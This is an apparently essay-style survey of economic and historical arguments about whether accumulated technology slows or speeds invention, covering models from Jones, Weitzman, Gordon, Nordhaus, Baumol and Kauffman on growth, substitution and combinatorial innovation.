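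The disruption index may not measure disruption. In 1974 two teams discovered the same new particle and cited each other's papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, explains that these mutual citations were enough to move both papers from the top few per cent of scores to the bottom 1%. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that the index ranks Iraq and Nigeria as the most disruptive countries in science, with positive scores for more than half of their papers, compared with 27% of China's. A low score shows that later authors still cite older work, but not how much of it they had to learn. The index is therefore weak evidence that the burden of knowledge is growing, and it can't provide a value for β.

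### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the subject matter of science gets more complicated the closer one looks, an effect they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they use the example of the brain, writing that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding the brain's structure gets harder as scientists learn more.

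Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to dispute Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the argument, human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, which the brake makes unlikely. According to an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time.

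Kurzweil's main reply to Allen, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), was that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. He argued that most of the apparent complexity must come from repeated patterns and learning.

Kurzweil's figure limits the length of the recipe for a brain, but it doesn't show that the recipe is easy to find or that the result is easy to understand. A short program can produce behaviour that takes years to explain. Later progress in AI has weakened Allen and Greaves's argument too. Developers trained large networks on data, the approach closest to building from scratch, and made rapid progress without a detailed theory of the brain or of the networks themselves. The complexity brake therefore applies to progress that depends on understanding, and engineers can sometimes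 make progress without that understanding.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues more broadly in The Collapse of Complex Societies (1988) that societies solve problems by adding specialists, offices, rules and equipment, all of which need upkeep every year. They tend to adopt the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so later additions bring less benefit for the same resources. Applied to research, this means that a growing share of effort goes into maintaining what earlier researchers built, such as laboratories, databases and old software, leaving less for new work.

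Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter tested the idea on American patents in a 2010 paper, "Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation". They found that patents per inventor had fallen since the 1970s while teams had grown, and took this as evidence of diminishing returns. But this is largely the same evidence as Benjamin Jones's. If each inventor is named on as many patents as before, but the average team grows from 1.73 to 2.33 people, patents per inventor must fall by 26%. Fort and colleagues divided patents by research input instead of by inventors and found an increase.

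### When every part affects others

Even a designer who fully understands a machine may find it hard to improve, because improving one part can make others worse. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as many parts, each with its own cost. In each attempt at improvement, a designer picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and every part it affects. The designer keeps the changes only if the combined cost of those parts falls.

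Suppose that low and high costs are equally likely in each draw. Halving the cost of a part that affects nothing else then halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, because only half as many possible versions would be an improvement. If the part forms a group with one other part, the two new costs must add up to less than the old total, and halving that total cuts the chance of success to a quarter of its previous value. With a group of three, the chance falls to an eighth.

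After many attempts, the cost c of the whole technology follows a simple rule:

c ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γ · d*)

Here t is the number of attempts so far, and γ (gamma) measures how rare cheap versions of a single part are. The design complexity, d*, is the number of parts in each group if all the groups are the same size. The table shows the effect of design complexity when γ is 1.

| Design complexity d* | α | Attempts needed for each halving of cost, compared with the previous halving | Reduction in cost from 1,000 times as many attempts |
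|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 times | 32-fold |
| 3 | 1/3 | 8 times | 10-fold |
| 4 | 1/4 | 16 times | 5.6-fold |

An α of 1/3 means that costs fall by about 20% each time the number of attempts doubles. Researchers often find a similar rate in real industries, where they usually use cumulative production as a stand-in for attempts.

In most designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A part can improve through any group of parts that contains it, and the smallest group offers the best chance. The part whose smallest group is largest therefore slows the improvement of the whole design, and the size of that group is d*. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which the smallest group had four parts for one part and no more than two for the rest. The part with the group of four came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed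 unchanged for long periods between large drops.

The model translates into Jones's equation if the level of technology A is 1/c and research effort R is the number of attempts per year. Then λ is 1, β is γ · d*, and the return to research, λ/β, is α. Interdependence therefore multiplies the fishing-out effect. A design whose parts depend on each other in groups of four has a β four times as high as one with independent parts, even though the individual parts are equally easy to improve.

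Computer chips don't fit the simplest version of the model. Their λ/β of about 5 implies that γ · d* is about 0.2. Since d* can't be less than 1, γ must be about 0.2 or less, so either better chip components were unusually easy to find or engineers did far better than random trial and error. McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better than random trial and error. Their model also keeps the connections between parts fixed, whereas real engineers often redesign them so that fewer parts affect one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology.

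### Replacing what people already use

Machines already in use can delay the adoption of a better design. Suppose an old machine costs $100 a year, made up of $40 for the purchase, spread over its life, and $60 to run it. A new design costs $80 a year in total. Anyone who needs a machine today should choose the new design. But someone who owns an old machine has already spent the purchase money, so they compare $80 with $60. If the old machine has no resale value, it makes sense to keep it until it wears out.

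Shared standards make replacement even harder, because each user gains little by switching before others do. In the 1990s, engineers published a successor to the internet's original address system, but much of the internet still uses the original.

Replacing existing systems mainly delays the benefits of discoveries and doesn't necessarily make discoveries harder. A constant ten-year delay doesn't change the long-run growth rate. But replacement slows research itself when researchers need the new system for their next step, as when a new chip design requires a new factory.

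### What copying an AI system would change

The main reply to the burden of knowledge is that an AI system only has to be trained once. Every human researcher must learn a field individually, but anyone with a trained system's file and enough hardware can run another copy. If training costs as much as a million days of research and the developer runs a million copies, the training cost per copy equals that of one day of research. The copies also don't retire, and one system can learn many specialties that would otherwise require a team.

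Copying a trained AI system removes most of the burden Benjamin Jones describes, because his argument depends on how hard it is to transfer knowledge between people. Some of the burden remains because developers have to train each new generation of AI system, and systems already in use have to absorb discoveries made after their training. Copying also can't pass on unrecorded knowledge, such as a technician's feel for a delicate instrument, unless the original system has learned it.

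Copies with the same training may also make the same mistakes and pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. *Uuring*, a report from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, describes a study of 41 million papers by human scientists, in which research that used AI tools covered 4.6% fewer topics than other research. This gives some reason for concern, but the narrowing is small and may reflect where scientists had plenty of data rather than a limit on what AI can explore.

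If the earlier rough calculation is right, removing the burden of knowledge would eliminate about a quarter of the fishing-out effect measured for the American economy. The return to research would rise from about 0.3 to 0.4, still far below 1. The gain would be larger if narrow expertise harms research in ways that team sizes and ages don't reflect.

Copying helps much less with complexity. It makes specialists easier to train and perhaps to coordinate, which reduces some of the upkeep Tainter describes. But if a natural system takes a thousand experiments to understand, a thousand copies still have to run those experiments.

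Running more copies of an AI system would not remove the interdependence between a design's parts either. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, extra copies provide more attempts but leave γ and d* unchanged, so making a thousand times as many attempts on a design with a d* of 3 still cuts its cost only tenfold. An AI system that could keep an entire design in mind might choose better changes or separate the parts, but that would depend on its design ability, not the number of copies. The owner of the old machine would also still have a reason to keep it, however many copies had worked on its replacement.

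## Why a later invention may change less than an earlier one

A sceptic could doubt that a singularity is coming even if discoveries stayed as easy to make as ever, because people who already have electric light, clean water and antibiotics may gain little from later inventions, however clever.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compares the technological change in his lifetime with that in his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw the introduction of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen faster computers, the contraceptive pill and other reproductive technologies. He concludes that he has witnessed less technological progress than his parents, let alone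 his grandparents.

Nordmann uses the comparison to deny that technology is accelerating, and he doesn't say why later inventions should matter less. An argument that would explain it runs like this:

1. An invention matters to people as much as life with it differs from life without it.
2. That difference depends on what they would otherwise use, and on which needs they still have.
3. Technology accumulates, so later inventions compete with better substitutes and meet less urgent needs.
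4. A technical advance of a given size therefore changes life less as time goes on.
5. A singularity requires the human world to change beyond prediction, so fast technical progress alone may not produce one.

Few people would dispute that an invention's value depends on the alternatives, but it takes historical evidence to show whether later inventions always face better ones. The argument also depends on a limit to how quickly advances arrive, because smaller advances can still add up to faster change. If each advance brings half the benefit but three times as many arrive each year, life changes one and a half times as fast.

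Two lifetimes are weak evidence for any of this. Nordmann compares his grandmother's eighty or so years with fifty-two of his own, and recent inventions had had little time to spread. He also wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by about 70% since 1970. Such a decline is easy to overlook because people rarely notice when they have avoided a stroke.

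Child mortality shows how rapid technical change can have a small effect on welfare. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 children in a country die before the age of five. An 80% fall saves 200 of them. Another 80% fall saves only 40 of the remaining 50, even if it takes just as much medical progress. Rich countries have cut child mortality by roughly another 80% or more since 1960, so medicine kept advancing while the number of children left to save shrank.

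A fall in σ, the response of output to technology, can slow technical progress only indirectly, if a less prosperous economy pays for less research.

### Gains that come only once

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) that many of the greatest improvements in American life could happen only once. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Once her house had a tap, no later invention could save her that work again. Heating and air conditioning brought buildings that had been freezing in winter and stifling in summer to a steady 22°C. The country went from 75% rural to 80% urban. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to 550 miles an hour on the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have since slowed slightly to save fuel.

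Gordon credits most of these gains to inventions made between 1870 and 1900, chiefly electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. Their spin-offs took until about 1970 to spread. Output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972 and then by 1.4% a year until 1996. Computers and the internet raised growth to 2.5% a year from 1996 to 2004, but it fell to 1.3% a year from 2004 to 2012. By his reckoning, the older inventions sustained fast growth for 81 years, compared with eight for computers and the internet.

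An invention that brings a one-time gain raises the level of output permanently, but it raises the growth rate only while people are adopting it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example and contrasts it with technologies that lead to further inventions and so affect growth for longer.

In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, calls the years from 1867 to 1914 the greatest watershed since settled farming. His *Innovation with grains of salt* describes the world of 2024 as just a version of the world of 1974. Power stations still use large steam turbines, steelmakers use blast furnaces, airliners use gas turbines and farmers depend on synthetic fertiliser. Smil makes an exception for computing, and he considers the gradual gains in efficiency since 1974 highly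 consequential because they made food, housing and energy affordable to more people.

Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather keep running water and indoor toilets but use only the electronics of 2002, or have every device of the following decade but carry their water in and their waste out. Nearly everyone would keep the plumbing. This shows that people put basic needs first, but it is little evidence of how much each decade contributed, because the choice compares the whole value of plumbing with only ten years of improvements to electronics. People would probably give up ten years of improvements to plumbing to keep the smartphone.

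Some of Gordon's limits exist because progress got harder, not because demand was satisfied. Nobody wants a living room heated beyond comfort, but many passengers would like to cross the Pacific in two hours. Aircraft stopped getting faster because extra speed uses too much fuel.

Other needs remain unmet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-assisted medical research could give people several more decades of healthy life. Most people would value that at least as much as central heating. Gordon and Smil make a good case that particular gains can't be repeated, but they can't show that no other large gains remain.

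### What people would have used instead

An invention can also meet an urgent need and still add little if something else would have met the need nearly as well. The economic historian Robert Fogel tested this on railways, which many historians had thought indispensable to American growth. In Railroads and American Economic Growth (1964), he asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places by canal, river and wagon. He called the extra cost the "social saving" of the railways.

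For farm products travelling from the Midwest to the East and South, boats were often cheaper per mile than trains. But boats were slow, lost more cargo and couldn't run in winter when northern waterways froze, so without railroads merchants would have needed larger stocks. Fogel estimated that railroads saved $73 million on these long journeys and $248 million on shorter journeys from farms to nearby markets, where wagons were the main alternative. The total of $321 million was 2.7% of gross national product (GNP).

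He then allowed for canals and better roads that Americans would probably have built without railways, which cut the figure to 1.8%. His rough estimate for all freight was less than 5%. At the growth rates of the time, an economy without railways would have reached the same output a year or so later.

Later economists mostly raised the estimate. A 1972 study by Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton added 2.6% of GNP for passenger travel, which Fogel had left out. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) calculated how well each county could reach its markets with and without trains. They found that removing the railways would have cut the value of farmland by 60%, an annual loss of about 3.2% of GNP. That is close to Fogel's first figure for farm products, but they thought new canals could have made up little of the loss.

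Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg (2024) found a much larger effect in manufacturing. Fogel's method counts the resources that cheaper transport saves. If factories in some counties were too small, meaning that extra output would have been worth more than the labour and materials needed to make it, then a railway that helped them expand added more than it saved on freight. Allowing for this, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated that the productivity of the American economy would have been about a quarter lower without railways. Their estimate depends on how well they measured those inefficiencies, but it suggests that Fogel's figure may miss most of the economic benefit.

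Substitutes are also better in some places than in others. Mexico had few navigable rivers, and the historian John Coatsworth estimated that its railways saved a quarter or more of national income in 1910. Fogel's reasoning therefore supports the claim that alternatives determine an invention's value, but it doesn't show that alternatives always improve with time. When antibiotics arrived, decades after railways and electric light, doctors had nothing nearly as good for many infections.

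### Cheaper light and its share of spending

The price people pay for something offers another way to predict how much an improvement will matter. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a rule, now called Hulten's theorem, that relates a productivity gain in one sector to the output of the whole economy:

percentage gain in total output ≈ (the sector's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage gain in the sector's productivity

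If lighting accounts for 10% of spending and becomes 10% more productive, total output rises by about 1%. If lighting accounts for 0.5%, the same improvement adds 0.05%. When A is the technology of a single sector, that sector's share of spending therefore serves as σ.

The theorem applies to small changes in an economy where markets already put resources to their best use. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's railway estimate is so large because they drop the assumption that markets do this. A tenfold fall in the price of light isn't a small change, so its value depends on how much more light people use as a result.

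Economists describe that response with the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which people increase their use of light, relative to other goods, when its relative price falls by 1%. The table shows how much consumers gain from a tenfold fall in the price of light, depending on the share of their spending that goes to light at the start.

| Elasticity ε | Increase in light used, relative to other goods | Gain if light took 10% of spending | Share of spending afterwards | Gain if light took 0.5% |
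|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 15% | 3.4% | 0.69% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 26% | 10% | 1.2% |

Every row shows the same technical improvement, but it is worth about 22 times as much to people who spend a tenth of their money on light. The table also shows when improvements become less valuable. If ε is below 1, cheaper light takes a smaller share of spending, so the next tenfold improvement is worth less. If ε equals 1, the share stays at 10% and the next improvement is worth another 26%. If ε is above 1, the share grows and each improvement is worth more than the last.

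The real price of light has fallen by far more than tenfold. The economist William Nordhaus traced it from wood fires to modern lamps in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). In 1800 a worker had to work for about five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of candlelight, roughly what an old 100-watt bulb gives in forty minutes. By 1992 less than half a second of work bought the same amount from a compact fluorescent lamp.

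Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) measured how the use of light in the United Kingdom changed as its price fell. Between 1800 and 2000, the price of light fell to less than a three-thousandth of its original level and use per person rose 6,500-fold, so spending on light per person at most roughly doubled. Income per person rose fifteenfold, so even though people found many new uses for light, the share of income they spent on it fell to about a seventh of its earlier level.

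William Baumol showed in the 1960s that industries that improve slowly can hold back growth in the whole economy. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform Beethoven as it did in 1820, but its players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards the industries that improve slowly, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

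Suppose half of all spending initially goes on goods whose productivity rises by 5% a year and half on services that never improve, and people always consume the two in fixed proportions. Output grows by about 2.5% a year at first. After fifty years, the goods take only 8% of spending and output growth has fallen to about 0.4% a year. Productivity in making the goods is still rising by 5% a year, so an observer can't infer the pace of invention there from the slowdown in output growth.

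### Tests for an economic singularity

Baumol's reasoning also works in reverse, and Nordhaus (2017) used it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* to look for signs of a coming singularity. For Nordhaus, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes his simulation, in which the amount of labour stays constant, information capital (mainly computers and software) improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, the improving input takes a growing share of income, and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation does not change.

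Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. Two were that productivity growth would speed up and that capital's share of income would climb towards 100%. The data moved in the opposite direction to four of the six predictions, including the one about productivity growth, which was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his conclusion that there would be no singularity before 2100.

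The tests can detect a transformation only after it has spread through the economy, so they can't detect the effects of AI systems that firms have yet to adopt. The forecast for 2100 also assumes that past relationships will continue, but a system that could replace an accountant would have a different elasticity of substitution from a spreadsheet that helps one. Nordhaus's results are therefore strong evidence that earlier computing hadn't begun an economic singularity, but weaker evidence about later AI.

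### Weak links

Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation, applies the same reasoning to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like choosing the matrix "weak links" because they limit the output of everything that depends on them. Nordmann gives the medical example of a chip that may extract far more measurements from a drop of blood, even though doctors already have more data than they can use.

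Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the formula holds only when ε is below 1. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with ε at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Half of workers' earnings equals about a third of GDP. If machines did the work behind those earnings with infinite productivity and ε were 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. With the same ε, even infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would raise output to only about 3.6 times its current level.

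These small numbers depend heavily on ε. If ε is 0.75, automating the same third of GDP multiplies output by 3.4. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, but these come from economies where machines could do only some kinds of work.

In the full model, automation spreads and also speeds up research. If machines keep improving and spreading as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income reaches infinity only once machines take over the last remaining tasks, in about 2060.

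Critics mainly dispute how soon that might be. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each camp takes such bottlenecks. The formula can't settle the disagreement because it shows how much the remaining tasks hold back output, but not how long people will have to keep doing them.

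### Inventions that had no share

Multiplying an improvement by its current share of spending doesn't work for things that don't yet exist. In 1930 antibiotics had no sales, so this calculation would have valued them at zero. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics could probably have cured, but he couldn't have bought one at any price.

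Economic statistics also miss much of the benefit of new goods after they arrive. Nordhaus calculated that conventional price indexes had understated the growth of lighting by a factor of at least 900 since the start of the industrial age. Slow measured growth therefore doesn't prove that recent inventions were minor.

But GDP also missed benefits of older inventions. First Things' *Rise and Fall of Growth* quotes Gordon's later book on how measures of real GDP mostly failed to capture running water, toilets, telephones and antibiotics. Counting those benefits could make his grandparents' generation look even more fortunate. Unmeasured benefits support the case for acceleration only if economists miss more of them now than they used to, which nobody has shown.

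### A richer base and a larger change

The Industrial Revolution is a counterexample to any general law that accumulated technology makes later revolutions smaller. It changed living standards more than the adoption of farming did, even though early farmers had started with far less technology. By 1750 Europeans already had ploughs, ocean-going ships, clocks, printing and thousands of years of farming experience.

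Farming fed far more people but left most of them poor. Living standards changed much more after 1800. On Gordon's figures, income per person in the leading economy tripled from about $1,150 in 1300 to $3,450 in 1800, then rose thirteenfold to $44,800 by 2007, all in 2005 prices. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites this acceleration as a reason not to assume that growth must stay steady.

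This reply refutes the general law but not Gordon's own position. He thinks the importance of inventions rose to a peak and then fell, which is consistent with the success of industry. Two revolutions are too few to show which pattern a third would follow.

### New work for cheap machines

Engineers can also increase a sector's share by finding new uses for its machines. Electric motors first replaced steam engines in factories and later ran refrigerators, lifts and washing machines. Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that using machines for new tasks has mattered more than improving them at their original tasks. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for additional tasks, they would have lost at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity.

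That figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated. If ChatGPT's estimate was twice the true rate, machines may have improved barely faster than workers at any given task, and the explanation loses most of its support. When an input becomes cheaper, new uses can keep its share of value added from shrinking, but whether they do depends on the technology. According to Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), computers are everywhere, yet rapid price falls have kept information technology to a few per cent of American value added.

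### Replacing labour altogether

A machine able to do everything a worker does would affect almost every sector, because workers currently earn about two-thirds of GDP and contribute to almost every product, including the machines themselves. Robots that could replace all labour could also build more robots, whereas better lighting doesn't remove the need for people to make lamps.

Trammell and Korinek explain that when machines need workers, adding more machines brings diminishing benefits because workers become scarce. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the extra machines supply the missing labour, and output can grow as fast as machines can build more machines. If technology also increases the number of machines each machine can build, growth becomes superexponential.

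They then add land and other natural resources as an input that nobody can multiply. In their model, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technical improvement divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines. Suppose general technology improves by 1% a year. Before full automation, machines receive a third of income, so growth is 1.5% a year. If machines receive 95% of income after full automation and natural resources receive the other 5%, growth rises to 20% a year.

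This is the most successful reply to the claim about shrinking shares, provided the replacement is complete or any remaining human work is easy to do without. If 5% of tasks always need people and nothing can substitute for them, those tasks become the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. Output still rises several-fold, but growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Automating all tasks therefore leads to a very different future from automating nearly all of them, and the same is true of research tasks.

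### Power and population

Technology changes the world through military competition as well as consumer spending. A household can have enough light, but a government comparing its weapons with a rival's may want any advantage it can get. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly 1% of what the American economy produced in a year, but it affected world politics far more than that share would suggest.

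Jones also argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring its dangers forward. A firm has to get many tasks right before it can sell a product, but an attacker may need to break only one part of a financial system or a virology laboratory. An AI system that adds little to GDP because it is good only at software could still do great damage.

Technology can also change how many people there are. Smil estimated in Enriching the Earth (2001) that about two-fifths of the world's population depended on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which accounts for a tiny part of world spending. Calculating only how much better off each existing person becomes would miss the billions of people the fertiliser helps to feed.

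Both examples weaken the inference that the world will change predictably if consumers gain only modestly, but they don't show that change will accelerate. States can deter one another. People in rich countries have had fewer children as they became richer, so the human population may also level off. The number of AI systems would instead depend on how much hardware their owners could build and power.

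## How accumulated technology can speed up invention

An invention that solves one problem can help people solve others, either as a part of later inventions or as a tool for making them. The economist W. Brian Arthur based a theory on this observation in The Nature of Technology (2009). A jet engine, for instance, contains compressors and turbines, which are themselves technologies made of smaller ones, such as blades and bearings. Arthur argued that inventors mostly combine existing technologies in new ways. In the 1980s, for example, the biochemist Kary Mullis devised what became the standard method of copying DNA from techniques that laboratories already used.

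In 2006 Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested this with a program that designed electronic circuits. It started with one simple component and combined components at random. Whenever a circuit met one of a list of needs, the program kept it as a component for further circuits. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. More than 10^177,554 possible circuits have the same numbers of inputs and outputs, so a search that started from scratch each time would almost certainly not have found it.

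### Pairs of ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth in which inventors combine existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. Each of n ideas can pair with n−1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs.

| Ideas | Possible pairs | Pairs per idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 |
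| 1,000 | 499,500 | 499.5 |

Ten times as many ideas make about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs are useless, but the useful ones become ideas that inventors can pair again. Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, where inventors start with 100 ideas, try every new pair in each round and find that 1% of them work. Rounding down each time gives these figures:

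| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New useful ideas | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |

The seventh round has 153 million untried pairs. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. The sixth round would have cost less than a tenth of that output, but the seventh would have cost seven times the full amount.

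Weitzman concluded that growth eventually depends on how many potential ideas people can process into usable form, because potential ideas become too plentiful to run out. If a constant share of tests of these ideas succeeds and each success raises the income available for more tests, growth settles at a steady exponential rate. Weitzman also found that growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder and the economy depends heavily on new ones, and that it can become infinite if combining them keeps getting easier.

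This makes tools as important as parts, because a tool can reduce the work each test takes. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of chess endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Building one takes a great deal of computing, but every later chess program can look up the answer. Software libraries save programmers work in the same way.

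### When good combinations are rare

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, but a light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle, not because it adds a second source of light. Charles Jones therefore counts only the best idea for each purpose. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) models inventors as combining any number of ingredients into recipes. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and 266 ingredients make about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Most of these recipes are poor combinations, like those the economist George Akerlof reportedly called "chicken ice cream".

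Suppose the quality of recipes follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the best recipe so far has a quality of 0, one in two new recipes will beat it. At a quality of 1, about one in six will, and at a quality of 5, fewer than one in three million. The difficulty of finding a better recipe grows explosively, but so does the number of recipes, and the two effects can cancel out.

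Whether they do depends on how quickly very good recipes become rare. The table shows what happens if the number of ingredients that inventors have explored grows by 4% a year.

| Distribution of quality | How common very good recipes are | Long-run growth in the best recipe's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | extremely rare | a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth falls towards zero |
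| Normal | very rare | 2% a year |
| Exponential | rare | 4% a year |
| Lognormal | less rare | a growth rate that itself rises by about 2% a year |
| Pareto | fairly common | a growth rate that itself rises by about 4% a year |

Lognormal and Pareto distributions therefore produce superexponential growth, though quality stays finite at every date. With normal or exponential distributions, even an enormous number of combinations gives only exponential progress, and only if ingredients keep multiplying. In Jones's model, they multiply because the number of researchers grows. If each researcher explores a fixed number of new ingredients a year, the model reduces to his earlier growth equation, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1 for the exponential distribution or 2 for the normal. With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth would then fall, even though many combinations remained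 untried.

Combining ideas still makes a very large difference. If researchers drew single ideas from the normal distribution instead of combining them, going from a thousand draws to a million would make the best idea only about 50% better.

Jones looks for evidence in patents. Where good recipes are rare, a typical improvement is small, so steady growth needs more and more improvements. In an older model by Samuel Kortum, each improvement is proportional to what came before, so steady growth needs only a constant number. American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But they received 186,000 in 2019, and annual breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Overall, the figures weakly favour Jones's model, because changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent and breakthrough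 patents were fairly flat between 1950 and 1980.

Other patent studies support the idea that technology grows by combination. Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three-quarters in recent decades. In *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, Clancy (2018) looked for two opposing forces in more than eighty years of patents and found a pattern consistent with both: inventors use up the best combinations of a set of components, but they also learn which components work together.

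### Who searches the recipes?

Jones assumes that researchers can sort through a combinatorially growing number of recipes at no extra cost. He points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining billions of positions, and that cooks don't need to make chicken ice cream to reject it. But if checking each recipe took even a small amount of paid work, progress would slow, because the number of recipes would grow much faster than the budget, which could grow only exponentially.

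Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, assume that researchers get worse at searching as the possible combinations of technologies multiply. Clancy notes that the American patent office's 150,000 or so detailed technology categories could form about 10^45,181 combinations. According to Clancy's essay, progress in the model slows but never stops. AI could help by searching more combinations than people can and by finding relevant work in other fields, but Agrawal and colleagues doubt that it could remove the limit permanently.

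Neither a person nor a machine could check that many combinations. But we can't infer much from the number about how well a selective search could do, because the circuit-building program also faced too many combinations to check and succeeded by reusing parts that already worked. How much a searcher can gain by choosing better depends on whether good combinations resemble one another enough for it to learn where to look.

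### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". With Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, he used the idea to explain the Industrial Revolution. If M is the number of kinds of goods, their equation is

new goods per period = P × (α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × groups of four)

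P sets the general chance that a group of goods produces a new one, and the α terms lower that chance for larger groups. In the main version of the model, any particular group of four is one-sixteenth as likely to produce a new good as a single good is. But 50 goods form 230,300 groups of four, so the large groups soon produce most of the new goods. Doubling the number of goods from 50 to 100 makes new ones appear almost sixteen times as fast.

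As a result, the stock stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises suddenly, even though P and the α terms never change. In Jones's equation, β is about −3 once groups of four dominate. *The TAP equation* (2022) adds a term for goods that disappear and reports that typical solutions still grow so fast that they effectively reach infinity in finite time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a continuous version that allows groups of any size, in which each extra object in the starting stock halves the time left until infinity.

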